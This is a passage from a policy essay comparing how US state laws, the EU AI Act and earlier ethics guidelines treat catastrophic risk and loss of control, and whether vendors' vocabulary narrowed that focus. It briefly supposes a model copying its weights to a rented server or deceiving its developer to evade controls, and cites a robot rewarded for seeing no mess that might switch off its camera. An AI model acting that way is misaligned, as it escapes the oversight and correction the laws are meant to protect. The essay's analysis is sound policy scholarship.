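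Groups outside industry also did much to shape the bill. Three advocacy organisations, Encode AI, Economic Security California Action and the Secure AI Project, sponsored it. Legislators also cited a report by experts whom Newsom had convened after he vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. The legislators' findings list "artificial intelligence-enabled hacking, biological attacks, and loss of control" as possible dangers. This wording resembles a sentence in the International AI Safety Report, which an international panel of experts wrote for governments. The New York State Senate's page about New York's own bill quotes that sentence, which refers to "AI-enabled hacking or biological attacks, and society losing control over general-purpose AI". The international report is therefore a more plausible source for the findings on hacking and control than any company document.

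The Center for AI Safety's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature* called the bill a "weaker sequel" to SB 1047, but noted that California would become the first US state to regulate catastrophic risk. Legislators had also weakened SB 53 itself. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee listed the changes they made "to address opposition concerns". They dropped independent audits, which would have begun in 2030, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million, and folded the definition of "dangerous capabilities" into that of "catastrophic risk". But the final law covers risks of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, whereas an earlier version covered only risks of more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

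New York's legislature passed a different bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025. It would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", which TechRepublic's *RAISE Act* explains as death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December but objected that it lacked "adequate specificity". She had already agreed with legislators to align it with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), and signed the amendments in March 2026.

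The amended text (New York State Senate, 2026) repeats California's definitions nearly word for word, along with the finding about industry best practice and the clause on system cards and model cards. *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* (Gluck, 2026) does not list the ban on releasing unreasonably risky models among the duties it sets out. New York gave up a rule that no company had written for itself in those terms when it replaced its own bill with a text modelled on company practice. The act kept its name, so "Responsible AI" is now part of the name of a law on catastrophic risk.

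New York is stricter in other ways. Developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days. The maximum penalty for a repeat violation is $3 million, compared with $1 million in California. A new office in New York's financial regulator can make further rules.

| Text | Models covered | Risk covered | Loss of control | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
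| UK guidance, 2023 | General-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced | Significant harm from misuse or accident | Named as a risk | Voluntary |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Nearly the same as the UK's | "Severe risks", which each company defines | Not named | Voluntary |
| AI Act and its code, 2024–25 | General-purpose models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Large-scale harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society from the most advanced capabilities | People cannot reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | Duties since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |
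| SB 53, 2025 | General models above 10²⁶ operations | Death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident involving weapons, autonomous crime or evasion of control | Named but not defined | In force since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act, as amended in 2026 | The same, if developed, deployed or operated in New York | The same | The same | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

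The two state laws may face a federal challenge. In December 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to contest state AI laws that stood in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

Even where a law names loss of control, developers may not have to report it. Suppose a model copies its own weights to a rented server, and staff delete the copy before anyone comes to harm. California and New York require a report on copied weights, or on loss of control, only if someone dies or is injured. If no one is hurt, the developer must report the event only if the model deceived the developer to get around its controls, did so outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and did so in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. A model that escaped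 through a security gap without deceiving anyone might not qualify. The EU code requires developers to consider "insider threats" when they decide how to protect a model, and these include the model copying itself out, whether or not anyone gets hurt.

### Who decides how much danger is too much

Company-written thresholds give developers a great deal of freedom. In its analysis of an early version of SB 53, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted that the bill did not "prescribe any particular standards" for developers' plans. The final law doesn't either. Suppose one company sets its threshold at doubling the number of amateurs who can plan a biological attack, and another sets it at five times the number. If both build models that triple the number, only the first has to add safeguards to comply with the law.

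CSET made the same criticism of the EU code, which lets companies choose how much risk is acceptable. But it saw an advantage in making them choose in advance, because a company then cannot quietly loosen its standards as a release date approaches. That protection is weaker in California, where a developer can change its framework at any time as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The developer could therefore release a model before explaining the change.

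The EU code lets regulators scrutinize companies more closely. Developers must send their full framework to the Commission's AI Office and justify each tier, and the office can dispute whether a tier is appropriate. But the code defines "best practice" as whatever developers of such models accept as best, which is a form of the legal endogeneity that Lauren Edelman described. To limit this problem, the code often requires the "state of the art", which it defines as going beyond best practice. That will work only if officials can tell the difference, and the code's chairs and vice-chairs urged the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people.

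Legislators had a practical reason to leave thresholds to companies, because METR and the UK government had both described the science of testing for these dangers as new and unreliable. A threshold written into law in 2025 could have been badly wrong. That uncertainty does not explain why California dropped independent audits, which would have let outsiders check whether companies followed their own rules.

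The laws do make those rules enforceable. California's attorney general can sue a large developer that breaks its own framework or makes a false statement about it. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of such a company's annual revenue. The EU can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### Whether present harms lost out

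Some critics think that talk of catastrophe helps companies by drawing attention away from the harm their products already do. The *Scientific American* opinion piece *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* cited wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, and discrimination in housing and criminal justice. It called for regulators to rely on research into real harms rather than "glorified press releases about existential risks".

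The drafts of the EU code offer some support for this view. In the first draft, of November 2024, large-scale discrimination was one of the main systemic risks that developers had to assess. By the third, in March 2025, it had moved to a list of risks for them to consider. In the final version, companies must draw on a set of examples that includes discrimination and privacy when they look for risks beyond the four compulsory ones, but they can conclude that a model poses no such systemic risk. Loss of control stayed on the compulsory list throughout. The drafters had a legal reason to favour it over discrimination. The Act limits systemic risk to dangers specific to the most advanced capabilities, and much simpler software can discriminate.

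Anderljung and colleagues had anticipated the objection. They wrote that regulators should urgently address the risks of current systems, and that rules for frontier AI should be only one part of a broader policy. The AI Act takes this approach, with separate duties for software used in hiring and lending. Of the two sets of rules, only those for general-purpose models apply so far, but the others were delayed for reasons unrelated to frontier AI.

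Defenders of the new laws can also point out that the EU's ethics guidelines, NIST's framework and the OECD's 2019 principles contained little about loss of control. Biden's order covered the subject, but Trump revoked the order after 15 months. SB 53 and the RAISE Act appear to be the first American statutes to name loss of control of an AI model, and both took their main mechanism from developers' own policies, so for this group of terms, the subject entered law through company vocabulary.

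Experiments can partly answer whether concern about one risk reduces concern about another, but California shows that a state can regulate both. In September 2025, Newsom signed SB 53 and the state's privacy agency finalised its rules on automated decisions about jobs, housing and credit.

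## What did the regulatory texts cover and leave out?

By the time legislators wrote the first laws on frontier AI, governments, companies and non-profits had published hundreds of AI guidelines. Between 2018 and 2023, several research teams collected these documents and counted how often different subjects appeared. This method, known as content analysis, can show whether fairness and transparency came up more often than loss of control and catastrophic risk, but not why.

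### Six surveys of AI guidelines

The earliest survey, *Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles* (Zeng, Lu and Huangfu, 2018), searched 27 lists of principles for keywords on ten topics. Software added words with related meanings, so a search for "fairness" would also find "unfair". One topic was artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence, which most of the lists did not mention.

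In *Artificial Intelligence: the global landscape of ethics guidelines*, Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) sorted passages from 84 documents by meaning. They found transparency in 73 documents and fairness in 68. They counted safety and security under a broader principle of avoiding harm, which appeared in 60. Where the guidelines specified a harm, it was usually discrimination, loss of privacy or bodily injury. The researchers had no category for human control or long-term risk. Their nearest category, freedom and autonomy, mostly covered matters such as consent and choice.

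In *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, Hagendorff (2020) chose 22 guidelines he considered internationally important. He counted a subject only if a guideline discussed it in at least a paragraph, except in very brief documents. Jessica Fjeld and her colleagues at Harvard (2020) used 36 documents and treated human control of technology as a separate theme. They found it in 69% of the documents, but defined it mainly as human oversight, meaning that important decisions stay open to human review.

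The largest of these surveys, *Worldwide AI ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2023), covers 200 documents from 37 countries. It sorts their contents into 17 principles and classifies each document by whether it deals with short-term problems, long-term ones or both. The table includes one more survey, *AI Ethics in the Public, Private, and NGO Sectors* (Schiff, Borenstein and colleagues, 2021), which compares documents by type of author.

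| Survey | Documents | Fairness | Transparency | Safety | Human control | Long-term or catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues, 2018 | 27 | Shown only in charts | Shown only in charts | Shown only in charts | Counted as safety | Most lists do not mention AGI or superintelligence |
| Jobin and colleagues, 2019 | 84 | 81% | 87% | 71%, as part of avoiding harm | No category | No category |
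| Hagendorff, 2020 | 22 | 82% | 73% | 73%, with cybersecurity | 55%, with auditing | None, according to Hagendorff |
| Fjeld and colleagues, 2020 | 36 | 100% | 94% | 81%, with security | 69% | No theme |
| Schiff and colleagues, 2021 | 112 | Among the top five topics | Among the top five topics | Among the top five topics | No figure given | Among the six least-covered topics |
| Corrêa and colleagues, 2023 | 200 | Among the top five principles | Among the top five principles | 78%, with reliability and security | No separate category | About 2% only long-term; 52% both |

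Safety appeared in these guidelines nearly as often as fairness and transparency. But the researchers grouped safety with reliability, cybersecurity or harm in general, so their counts show little about how often the guidelines addressed loss of control. Human control appeared less often, and long-term risk was rare in the studies that counted it.

The surveys share many documents, so they support one another less than the same number of independent surveys would. Corrêa and colleagues took most of their documents from two public collections, one by Zeng and colleagues and another that Hagendorff had used to check for missing guidelines. Schiff and colleagues went through the documents that Jobin and colleagues had cited. Several surveys therefore count the same documents, including the Asilomar principles and Google's principles.

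### How rare was long-term risk?

Hagendorff's zero for AGI cannot be right. His sample includes the Asilomar principles, which call for planning against catastrophic or existential risks, and the OpenAI Charter, which is entirely about AGI. In his 2019 preprint, Hagendorff called the absence of AGI and existential threats "the most striking aspect" of what the guidelines left out. In the published version, he listed AGI among the omissions that "can be justified" because he considered it purely speculative. He added that guidelines could still discuss whether to prohibit some research in the area.

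Corrêa and colleagues' figure of 52% for documents with both short-term and long-term concerns has the opposite problem. They put existential risks in this group, but also interference in elections, autonomous weapons, environmental damage and job losses. A guideline that recommended retraining workers would be counted with one that planned for superintelligence. The survey therefore shows only that between about 2% and 54% of guidelines discussed catastrophic risk.

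Schiff and colleagues give a better idea of how much attention these risks received, because they had a specific topic for AGI and existential threats. They scored each document on 25 topics, giving 0 for no mention, 1 for a passing mention and 2 for a substantial discussion. AGI and existential threats had one of the lowest average scores. Even this score overstates the support for acting on such risks, since most of the documents that discussed them called them uncertain or unrealistic. A document can score a point for mentioning a risk only to dismiss it. The footnote that replaced the EU expert group's section on long-term risks could have scored a point this way.

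The researchers disagreed about whether the gap was a problem. Zeng and colleagues wanted drafters to plan for AGI and superintelligence. Corrêa and colleagues called the lack of attention to safety "alarming", and suggested that people in AI might not know about long-term risks, or might consider them unreal or less urgent.

### Were company documents narrower?

Company documents covered fewer subjects than those from governments or non-governmental organisations (NGOs). Schiff and colleagues compared 54 documents from governments and intergovernmental bodies, 26 from the private sector and 32 from NGOs, counting universities and professional associations as NGOs. Two people scored each document separately and then discussed their differences.

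| Measure | Public sector | Non-governmental organisations | Private sector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of topics, out of 25 | 16.6 | 15.5 | 12 |
| Average score per topic, from 0 to 2 | 1.02 | 1.02 | 0.76 |
| Average length in pages | 39 | 46 | 14 |

Companies scored lower mainly because they left topics out. When the researchers considered only the topics each document mentioned, the average scores in all three sectors were between 1.5 and 1.63.

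Shorter documents have less room for topics, which probably explains part of the difference, but not all of it. For example, by Hagendorff's counts, the Asilomar principles cover 12 of his subjects in 646 words and the Beijing AI Principles cover 13 in 766, while Google's principles cover 6 in 882.

Schiff and colleagues also found that companies ranked bias, transparency, consent and trust relatively high among their concerns. Non-governmental organisations gave more attention than companies did to accountability, hostile use of AI, misinformation and explainability. The researchers thought that companies might favour problems that concern their customers and appear to have a technical fix. This comparison is the best survey evidence that vendors' own lists leaned toward fairness and transparency.

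Government documents, however, covered the broadest range of topics of the three groups, and they stood out for their attention to unemployment and economic growth. Schiff and colleagues concluded that an economic motive shaped government documents at least as openly as company ones. AGI and existential threats were not prominent in any sector.

The marks in Hagendorff's preprint allow a comparison on particular subjects. It covers 21 guidelines, eight of which he classified as coming from industry.

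| Subject | Industry guidelines that discuss it | Other guidelines that discuss it |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 6 of 8 | 11 of 13 |
| Transparency | 4 of 8 | 11 of 13 |
| Safety and cybersecurity | 6 of 8 | 9 of 13 |
| Human oversight, control and auditing | 3 of 8 | 9 of 13 |

Industry's guidelines discussed safety about as often as the others did, but discussed human oversight much less often. They also discussed transparency less often, which would be surprising if companies promoted it in place of harder subjects. There were so few documents, though, that reclassifying one or two could change these findings.

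Hagendorff reports that industry guidelines cover 9.1 subjects on average, against 10.8 for those from science. Two of his eight industry guidelines are very long documents from IEEE, the engineers' association, and without them the industry average falls to 6.8. Counting IEEE as industry therefore hides most of the difference between companies and scientists. Zeng and colleagues instead grouped IEEE with academics and non-profits, along with the trade association ITI and the Partnership on AI.

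*Companies Committed to Responsible AI* (de Laat, 2021), which surveyed the principles of 19 firms that develop their own AI, reports a similar result on human control. All 19 promised fairness or an absence of bias, and 18 promised transparency or explainability, but only four mentioned human control or supervision of AI: Google, Telefónica, Philips and Element AI. The survey excluded OpenAI, the developer whose principles dealt most directly with catastrophic risk, because it had only recently started selling products.

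Corrêa and colleagues' figures suggest that companies also looked less far ahead than governments. Companies wrote 24% of the 200 documents, but 33% of those that dealt only with short-term problems. On those shares, roughly 31 of the 48 company documents dealt only with short-term problems, compared with about 19 of the 48 government documents. Universities and non-profits wrote the few documents that dealt only with long-term problems.

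Companies also understood the same subjects differently from other organizations. Jobin and colleagues found that private-sector documents referred to discrimination much less often than to fairness or bias. Companies mostly suggested technical solutions for making AI more transparent, whereas data protection offices and non-profits were the main supporters of audits. A count of documents that mention transparency would not distinguish between these proposals.

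### What four official texts covered

The surveys include few laws and little detail about individual official texts. The OECD's principles, the European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act, NIST's risk framework and Colorado's 2024 act are a useful sample because they include voluntary guidance, a draft law and a statute. The numbers in brackets identify the provisions, and Colorado's section numbers all begin with 6-1.

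| Subject | OECD Principles, 2019 | AI Act proposal, April 2021 | NIST framework, 2023 | Colorado act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | Respect non-discrimination, equality and fairness (1.2) | Examine the data behind high-risk systems for possible biases (Article 10) | Evaluate fairness and bias and document the results (Measure 2.11) | Take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination (1702, 1703) |
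| Disclosure | Make people aware that they are dealing with AI, and let those affected understand the outcome (1.3) | Give instructions to users of high-risk systems (Article 13); tell people that they are dealing with AI, and label deepfakes (Article 52) | Make systems transparent and explainable (3.4, 3.5) | Notify people about AI in consequential decisions (1703) and in direct dealings with them (1704) |
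| Human oversight | Provide safeguards "such as capacity for human determination" (1.2) | Let people monitor, override and stop a high-risk system (Article 14) | Define, assess and document oversight (Map 3.5) | Allow an appeal to a person if technically feasible (1703) |
| General-purpose capability | Nothing | No duty; suppliers of pre-trained models should cooperate with firms that build on them (recital 60) | Monitor pre-trained models used in development (Manage 3.2) | No duty; most chatbots are exempt unless they contribute to consequential decisions (1701) |
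| Loss of control | Nothing | Nothing beyond the ability to stop a system (Article 14) | Be able to deactivate a system that departs from its intended use (Manage 2.4) | Nothing |
| Catastrophic harm | Nothing specific; systems should not pose "unreasonable safety risk" (1.4) | No general duty; some infrastructure systems are high-risk because failure could endanger many lives (recital 34) | Stop development and deployment safely where catastrophic risks are present (1.2.3) | Nothing |

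All four texts cover bias, disclosure and human oversight. None requires anyone to find out what a general-purpose model can do, and none describes a system that resists correction. NIST's text came closest to addressing both loss of control and catastrophic harm, but it was only advisory. The topic clusters Pham and colleagues found in American bills have a similar gap.

The texts differ in how much they require, even on the subjects they share. The OECD mentioned human oversight briefly, as an example of a safeguard. The Commission drafted a whole article on it, which included a warning that people tend to rely too much on a machine's output. Colorado legislators required human review only after an unfavourable decision, so a company could let its software run unsupervised until someone appealed. A survey that records only whether a document mentions human oversight would give all three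 texts the same score.

Colorado's legislators also referred to NIST's framework as a guide to what a reasonable risk management programme should contain. But a company needed the programme only to manage the risk of discrimination, so the reference to NIST did not bring catastrophic risk into the act.

### Why the 2021 AI Act proposal missed general models

The Commission organised its proposal around what people would use an AI system for. It sorted uses into four groups:

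- **Prohibited uses** (Article 5), such as social scoring by public authorities and some kinds of manipulation.
- **High-risk uses** (Article 6), which covered AI that serves as a safety component in products such as machinery and medical devices, and listed uses in eight areas, including education, employment and policing.
- **Uses that required disclosure** (Article 52), such as chatbots and deepfakes.
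- **All other uses**, for which companies could adopt voluntary codes (Article 69).

Whether a system was high-risk depended mainly on its "intended purpose", the use its provider intended. Suppose that in 2021 a developer released a language model for writing and answering questions, and that the model could also give useful help to someone trying to make a virus more contagious. Because the developer did not intend the model for any of the listed uses, the developer would not have had to test for this ability. If another firm then used the model to build software that ranked job applicants, that firm would have had to check its data for bias, document the system and arrange human oversight. The model's developer would still have had no binding duties as its supplier.

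The Commission could not easily have filled this gap after the law passed. Under Article 7, it could add uses to the high-risk list, but only within the eight existing areas. A rule about dangerous capabilities would have needed new legislation. OpenAI had already begun offering access to GPT-3, a general model, in June 2020, ten months before the proposal. EU governments and the European Parliament added separate rules for general models during the negotiations.

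The proposal covered some very serious harms. The Commission classified AI that helps run road traffic or water, gas and electricity supplies as high-risk, because a failure could endanger life "at large scale". Providers of high-risk systems also had to report serious incidents, including deaths and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. These rules applied when a system failed in a known job, but did not cover a general model whose abilities nobody had planned for.

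### What the counts cannot measure

A single binding article can matter more than many mentions in voluntary guidelines. Article 5 of the 2021 proposal could have banned public authorities from scoring citizens, and a company that broke the article could have been fined up to €30 million or 6% of its worldwide turnover. Jobin and colleagues' survey counts each of its 84 documents equally, whatever its legal force. Corrêa and colleagues recorded legal force separately and found that only 4.5% of their 200 documents proposed binding rules. Their figures therefore describe what organisations were willing to recommend, which may differ from what governments were willing to enforce.

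Counting words creates further errors because the same word can refer to different subjects. Zeng and colleagues found "race" both in warnings about an arms race and in passages on racial bias. The Asilomar principles treat "self-improvement" by AI systems as a danger, while a Japanese code of ethics treats self-improvement by researchers as a virtue. "Alignment" can also mean suiting customers, as in IBM's advice, quoted by Corrêa and colleagues, that designers should align AI with the "norms and values of your user group". Corrêa and colleagues put human-centred design and alignment under one principle, so their count for it doesn't measure how many documents dealt with keeping a powerful system under control.

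Even careful readers disagree about what a document covers. In the table in Hagendorff's preprint, the OECD's column has no mark for explainability, although one of the OECD's five principles is called "transparency and explainability". Google's column has no mark for transparency or explainability, whereas de Laat counted Google's promise of "relevant explanations". Hagendorff ignored brief mentions in longer documents and de Laat counted them, and both rules are reasonable.

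Disagreement about safety bears more directly on whether company vocabulary narrowed what regulators looked at. Zeng and colleagues treated "human control" as a keyword for safety, while Fjeld and colleagues made human control a separate theme. Suppose the only relevant sentence in a guideline is "People must be able to shut down an AI system." Zeng and colleagues' first list of keywords would miss this sentence because it doesn't contain the phrase "human control". Fjeld and colleagues would probably count it as human control, Jobin and colleagues could count it as avoiding harm, and Hagendorff could count it as oversight. A reader couldn't tell from any of these counts whether the writer was thinking of a faulty factory robot or a system capable of resisting shutdown.

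An omission is also more significant in a text with a broad scope. Colorado's act was a consumer protection law about decisions such as hiring and lending, so it is not surprising that it left out catastrophic risk. The Commission wrote its proposal as a law on the safety of products and services in the EU's single market, so a list of uses was a natural way to organise it. The OECD and NIST were less constrained because both were writing general advice about all kinds of AI, yet only NIST mentioned catastrophic risk.

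## Did the borrowed vocabulary cause the narrow focus?

Before 2023, vendors' lists and official texts both contained little about loss of control or catastrophic risk. Vendors' vocabulary may have caused this gap in the official texts, or it may have reinforced a focus that regulators already had. Alternatively, something else may have led vendors and regulators to the same subjects.

| Explanation | What one would expect to find if it is true |
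|---|---|
| The vocabulary caused the narrow focus | Regulators considered loss of control before they took up vendors' wording and dropped it afterwards. Texts from the same years that borrow less from vendors are broader. |
| The vocabulary reinforced an existing focus | Regulators concentrated on bias and privacy before 2017. Those who used vendors' headings were slower than others to add new risks. |
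| Both had common causes | Regulators with no link to vendors chose the same subjects at about the same time. Vendors and regulators both changed their focus when the underlying causes changed. |

Vendors' lists and official texts would resemble each other under all three explanations, so we can't use the resemblance to choose between them. Dates and comparisons are more useful.

### How words can set an agenda

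Political scientists use "agenda-setting" to mean influence over which subjects decision-makers consider, as distinct from influence over what they decide. In a classic 1962 account, Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz argued that a group can exercise power by confining debate to issues that do not threaten it, so that other issues never come to a vote. A related idea is framing, which Robert Entman defined in 1993 as making some aspects of a subject more prominent, in a way that suggests what the problem is, who caused it and what to do about it.

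Suppose a ministry organises its AI work under five headings: fairness, transparency, privacy, safety and accountability. It gives each heading to a team, which hires specialists and invites comments. A researcher writes to warn that a future system might resist being shut down. The letter goes to the safety team, whose members used to test cars and medical devices. They have no method for assessing the warning and nobody to pass it to, so they file it. A year later the ministry reviews the evidence its teams have gathered, finds nothing on loss of control, and keeps the same five headings.

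The headings kept loss of control off this ministry's agenda, although nobody there had decided it was unimportant. Whether the headings caused the gap depends on why the ministry chose them. If officials copied them from a vendor, the vendor's vocabulary was the cause. If officials chose them because people were already complaining about bias and privacy, the vocabulary only made an existing focus harder to change.

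### Ochigame's argument about "ethical AI"

Rodrigo Ochigame's *The Invention of “Ethical AI”* (The Intercept, 2019) makes the best-known argument that firms promoted "ethical AI" as part of a strategy to avoid legally enforceable restrictions. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger had made a similar charge in Times Higher Education eight months earlier, but Ochigame had worked for 14 months as a graduate researcher in an AI ethics group at the MIT Media Lab and had seen some of the drafting from inside.

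Ochigame distinguished voluntary principles, moderate laws that require technical adjustments, and restrictive laws that limit or ban a technology. Technology firms tended to support the first two and oppose the third. Talk of "bias" and "fairness" suited this position, because a company can correct a biased product and keep selling it. In 2018 Facebook announced a tool to search for bias, and IBM released one called AI Fairness 360. In 2019 San Francisco and three other cities banned facial recognition, while Microsoft lobbied in Washington state for a law that required tests for bias.

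The most detailed evidence concerns the Partnership on AI, of which the Media Lab was a member. In November 2018 the Partnership's staff asked academic members to help with a statement on S.B. 10, a California measure that replaced cash bail and expanded the use of software to score defendants' risk before trial. Ochigame and several colleagues opposed such software altogether. One of them complained that the draft described a technical problem that better data could solve. The staff then added that many experts thought nobody should be detained based on a score without an individual hearing. Joichi Ito, the lab's director, complained privately that the Partnership would "water down stuff we try to say".

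These messages are good evidence that some people in the Partnership's own network thought it was softening their advice. But Ochigame was a party to the dispute, and Ito did not respond to requests for comment. As Ochigame pointed out, none of the large firms in the Partnership sold software for scoring defendants, so they had little money at stake in this case.

The argument also concerns a different kind of narrowing, in the remedies that regulators considered. Ochigame complains that talk of fairness displaced bans on technologies already in use, such as facial recognition. That could happen without affecting how much attention regulators paid to loss of control. Later work in the same tradition has a similar aim. Parviainen (2024), in *Big Tech’s Capitalization of AI Ethics*, called for scholars to move beyond a "narrow focus on fairness, accountability, and transparency", but towards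 the profit motives of technology companies and their effects on equality.

One objection to such arguments is that they blame ethics for what companies do with it. The legal scholar Elettra Bietti called this "ethics bashing" in a 2021 article and argued that moral philosophy can still help people judge technology even if firms misuse its language. Ochigame had conceded that some of the research was "useful and nuanced". The timing is also a difficulty for the argument, because computer scientists held workshops on fairness in machine learning from 2014, three years before the $27 million fund for AI ethics that Ito helped run.

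One of Ochigame's own examples supports the idea of a common cause. Cynthia Dwork was the lead author of a 2012 paper, written with Microsoft colleagues, that helped found research on algorithmic fairness. She told Ochigame that discriminatory advertising had long concerned her. She said Microsoft's managers encouraged the work because the firm was building a new advertising system and would benefit from a service "free of regulatory problems". In her account, then, existing law had already given the company a reason to care about fairness.

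### What policy experts said about industry influence

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) is the most systematic study of how companies shape American AI policy. It examines regulatory capture, defined as a policy outcome against the public interest that results from industry's influence on policymakers. By this definition, a law that companies helped to write is capture only if it is also against the public interest.

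In January and February 2024 the first author held 17 interviews of 40 to 60 minutes each. The interviewees included a current and a former congressional staffer, five academics or researchers, and members of advocacy groups and think tanks in the United States and Europe. None worked for a developer of general-purpose models at the time. The interviewer showed them a table of ways industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most.

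| Form of influence | Interviews in which experts considered it important |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as lobbying and private meetings | 13 |
| Influence through academics | 10 |
| Control over what information officials receive | 9 |
| The status of technical experts and executives | 7 |
| Influence through the media | 7 |

These figures show that almost all the interviewees worried about agenda-setting, but they do not measure how much it changed policy. The table of options may have prompted some answers, and the sample left out the companies' own staff. Most interviewees did not believe that industry had already captured American policy on general-purpose AI. They usually feared that it would obtain weak rules or none.

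Some of the interviewees' examples do concern wording and measurement. An AI ethics researcher said that companies treated the demographic diversity of generated images and text as the "holy grail" of ethics, although it was a small part of the problem. Others objected to a different vocabulary. A think tank executive said that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and the companies' promises to the White House "essentially" set the agenda for regulation. That policy is about catastrophic risk, so the interviews support the idea that companies can direct officials' attention, but not that they always direct it towards fairness.

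Such influence is easier because officials depend on outside experts. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) observes that policymakers who recognise that they don't understand AI turn to experts, many of whom work for the largest technology companies. Academics are not always independent either. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2020), which compares technology companies with the tobacco industry, recounts how a former Google policy employee deliberately used a professor to influence policy. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) criticises a prominent policy article on the grounds that five of its 17 authors had undisclosed ties to for-profit companies.

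Such ties could affect which risks officials hear about even if no official borrowed a company's words. They may therefore explain the gap without any effect from vocabulary, though they may also be how the vocabulary spread. They also make academics a less reliable comparison group in cases such as the EU's ethics guidelines, where two professors reportedly forced the removal of the passage on long-term risks.

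### What the White House had decided by October 2016

The US government had chosen its priorities before "responsible AI" became a common label. The National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, a White House report, came out on 12 October 2016, about seven months before PwC's study. It followed five public workshops that year and 161 responses to a White House request for information.

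The Council considered superintelligence directly. It described the possibility that AI systems would design better AI systems until machines passed beyond people's ability to understand or control them. It then concluded that such concerns "should have little impact on current policy". Its reasoning had three steps:

1. General AI, meaning a system at least as capable as a person across the full range of mental tasks, was at least decades away.
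2. In the near to medium term, the government should adopt almost exactly the same policies whether or not the fears were justified.
3. The best preparation for extreme risks was to deal with existing problems of security, privacy and safety, while paying for research on the longer term.

The second step is the weakest. Someone who took the fears seriously might want developers to test their most capable models for dangerous abilities or protect those models from theft. A government that expects no such abilities for decades would have much less reason to want these measures, and both appear in the laws on frontier AI that followed.

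This was an informed choice, because people had put the opposing view to the government. *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016), from MIRI, a research institute concerned with extreme risks from AI, covers both the safety submissions and the Council's answer. It is therefore hard to argue that officials overlooked superintelligence because they lacked words for it.

Industry may still have influenced the decision through a forecast. The Council attributed its estimate of "at least decades" to "the current consensus of the private-sector expert community". It also noted that some influential industry leaders had publicised the fears, so it heard more than one opinion from business.

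The Council covered fairness at length, and it traced the subject to the government's own reports on big data from 2014 and May 2016. It recommended extra care when federal agencies use AI for "consequential decisions about individuals", a phrase close to the one at the centre of the later state bills. It did cite an Accenture paper, but on AI's economic benefits. Terah Lyons, a White House adviser on the subcommittee that developed the report, later ran the Partnership on AI. She could have carried ideas about fairness and accountability from government to industry.

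The Council also addressed control. Its "Safety and Control" section quoted at length from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper on accidents in machine learning. The paper describes a cleaning robot that is rewarded when it sees no mess, and so might learn to switch off its camera instead of cleaning. Four of the paper's six authors worked at Google or OpenAI, and its first author, Dario Amodei, spoke at one of the workshops. Company researchers thus helped bring a technical account of badly controlled AI into an official text months before vendors started to promote "responsible AI".

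The White House report is strong evidence against the idea that vendors' vocabulary created the American focus on fairness. It fits the reinforcement explanation much better, but it also fits the idea that everyone was responding to the same events.

### Bias had victims and measurements

One of those events was a ProPublica investigation published in May 2016, which the Council said people often cited at its workshops. The journalists examined COMPAS, commercial software that some American courts used to estimate whether a defendant would commit another crime. They obtained scores for more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked who faced new charges within two years. Among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS had given a medium or high risk score to 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white ones.

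The software's maker, Northpointe, replied that a given score meant roughly the same chance of reoffending for defendants of either race. Both findings can be true. Suppose software rates people in two groups of 100 as high or low risk. In both groups, 70% of those rated high risk and 20% of those rated low risk reoffend, but one group has more reoffenders overall.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
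| People who reoffend | 50 | 30 |
| Rated high risk | 60, of whom 42 reoffend | 20, of whom 14 reoffend |
| Rated low risk | 40, of whom 8 reoffend | 80, of whom 16 reoffend |
| People who do not reoffend but were rated high risk | 18 of 50 (36%) | 6 of 70 (9%) |

A rating implies the same chance of reoffending in both groups, as Northpointe wanted. Yet a person in group A who would not reoffend is about four times as likely to be rated high-risk as one in group B. Later in 2016, researchers proved that an imperfect score cannot meet both standards of fairness when the groups reoffend at different rates. Legislators therefore had a documented harm, identifiable victims and a dispute that engineers could not settle.

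The 2018 study Gender Shades had a similar effect on the debate over facial analysis. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that predict a person's gender from a photograph. They used 1,270 pictures of members of African and European parliaments. Error rates reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women but no more than 0.8% for lighter-skinned men.

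Vendors looking for a harmless subject were unlikely to choose bias, since Microsoft and IBM had just failed a public test for it. Ochigame's argument still partly holds, because a firm can reduce its error rate and then claim to have solved the problem. But journalists and researchers, as well as companies' public relations staff, pushed for discussion of bias.

No comparable evidence existed for loss of control. A drafter in 2018 could read about laboratory systems that exploited badly written goals, but could not interview anyone harmed by an AI system that prevented its own shutdown.

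### Existing law already covered fairness and transparency

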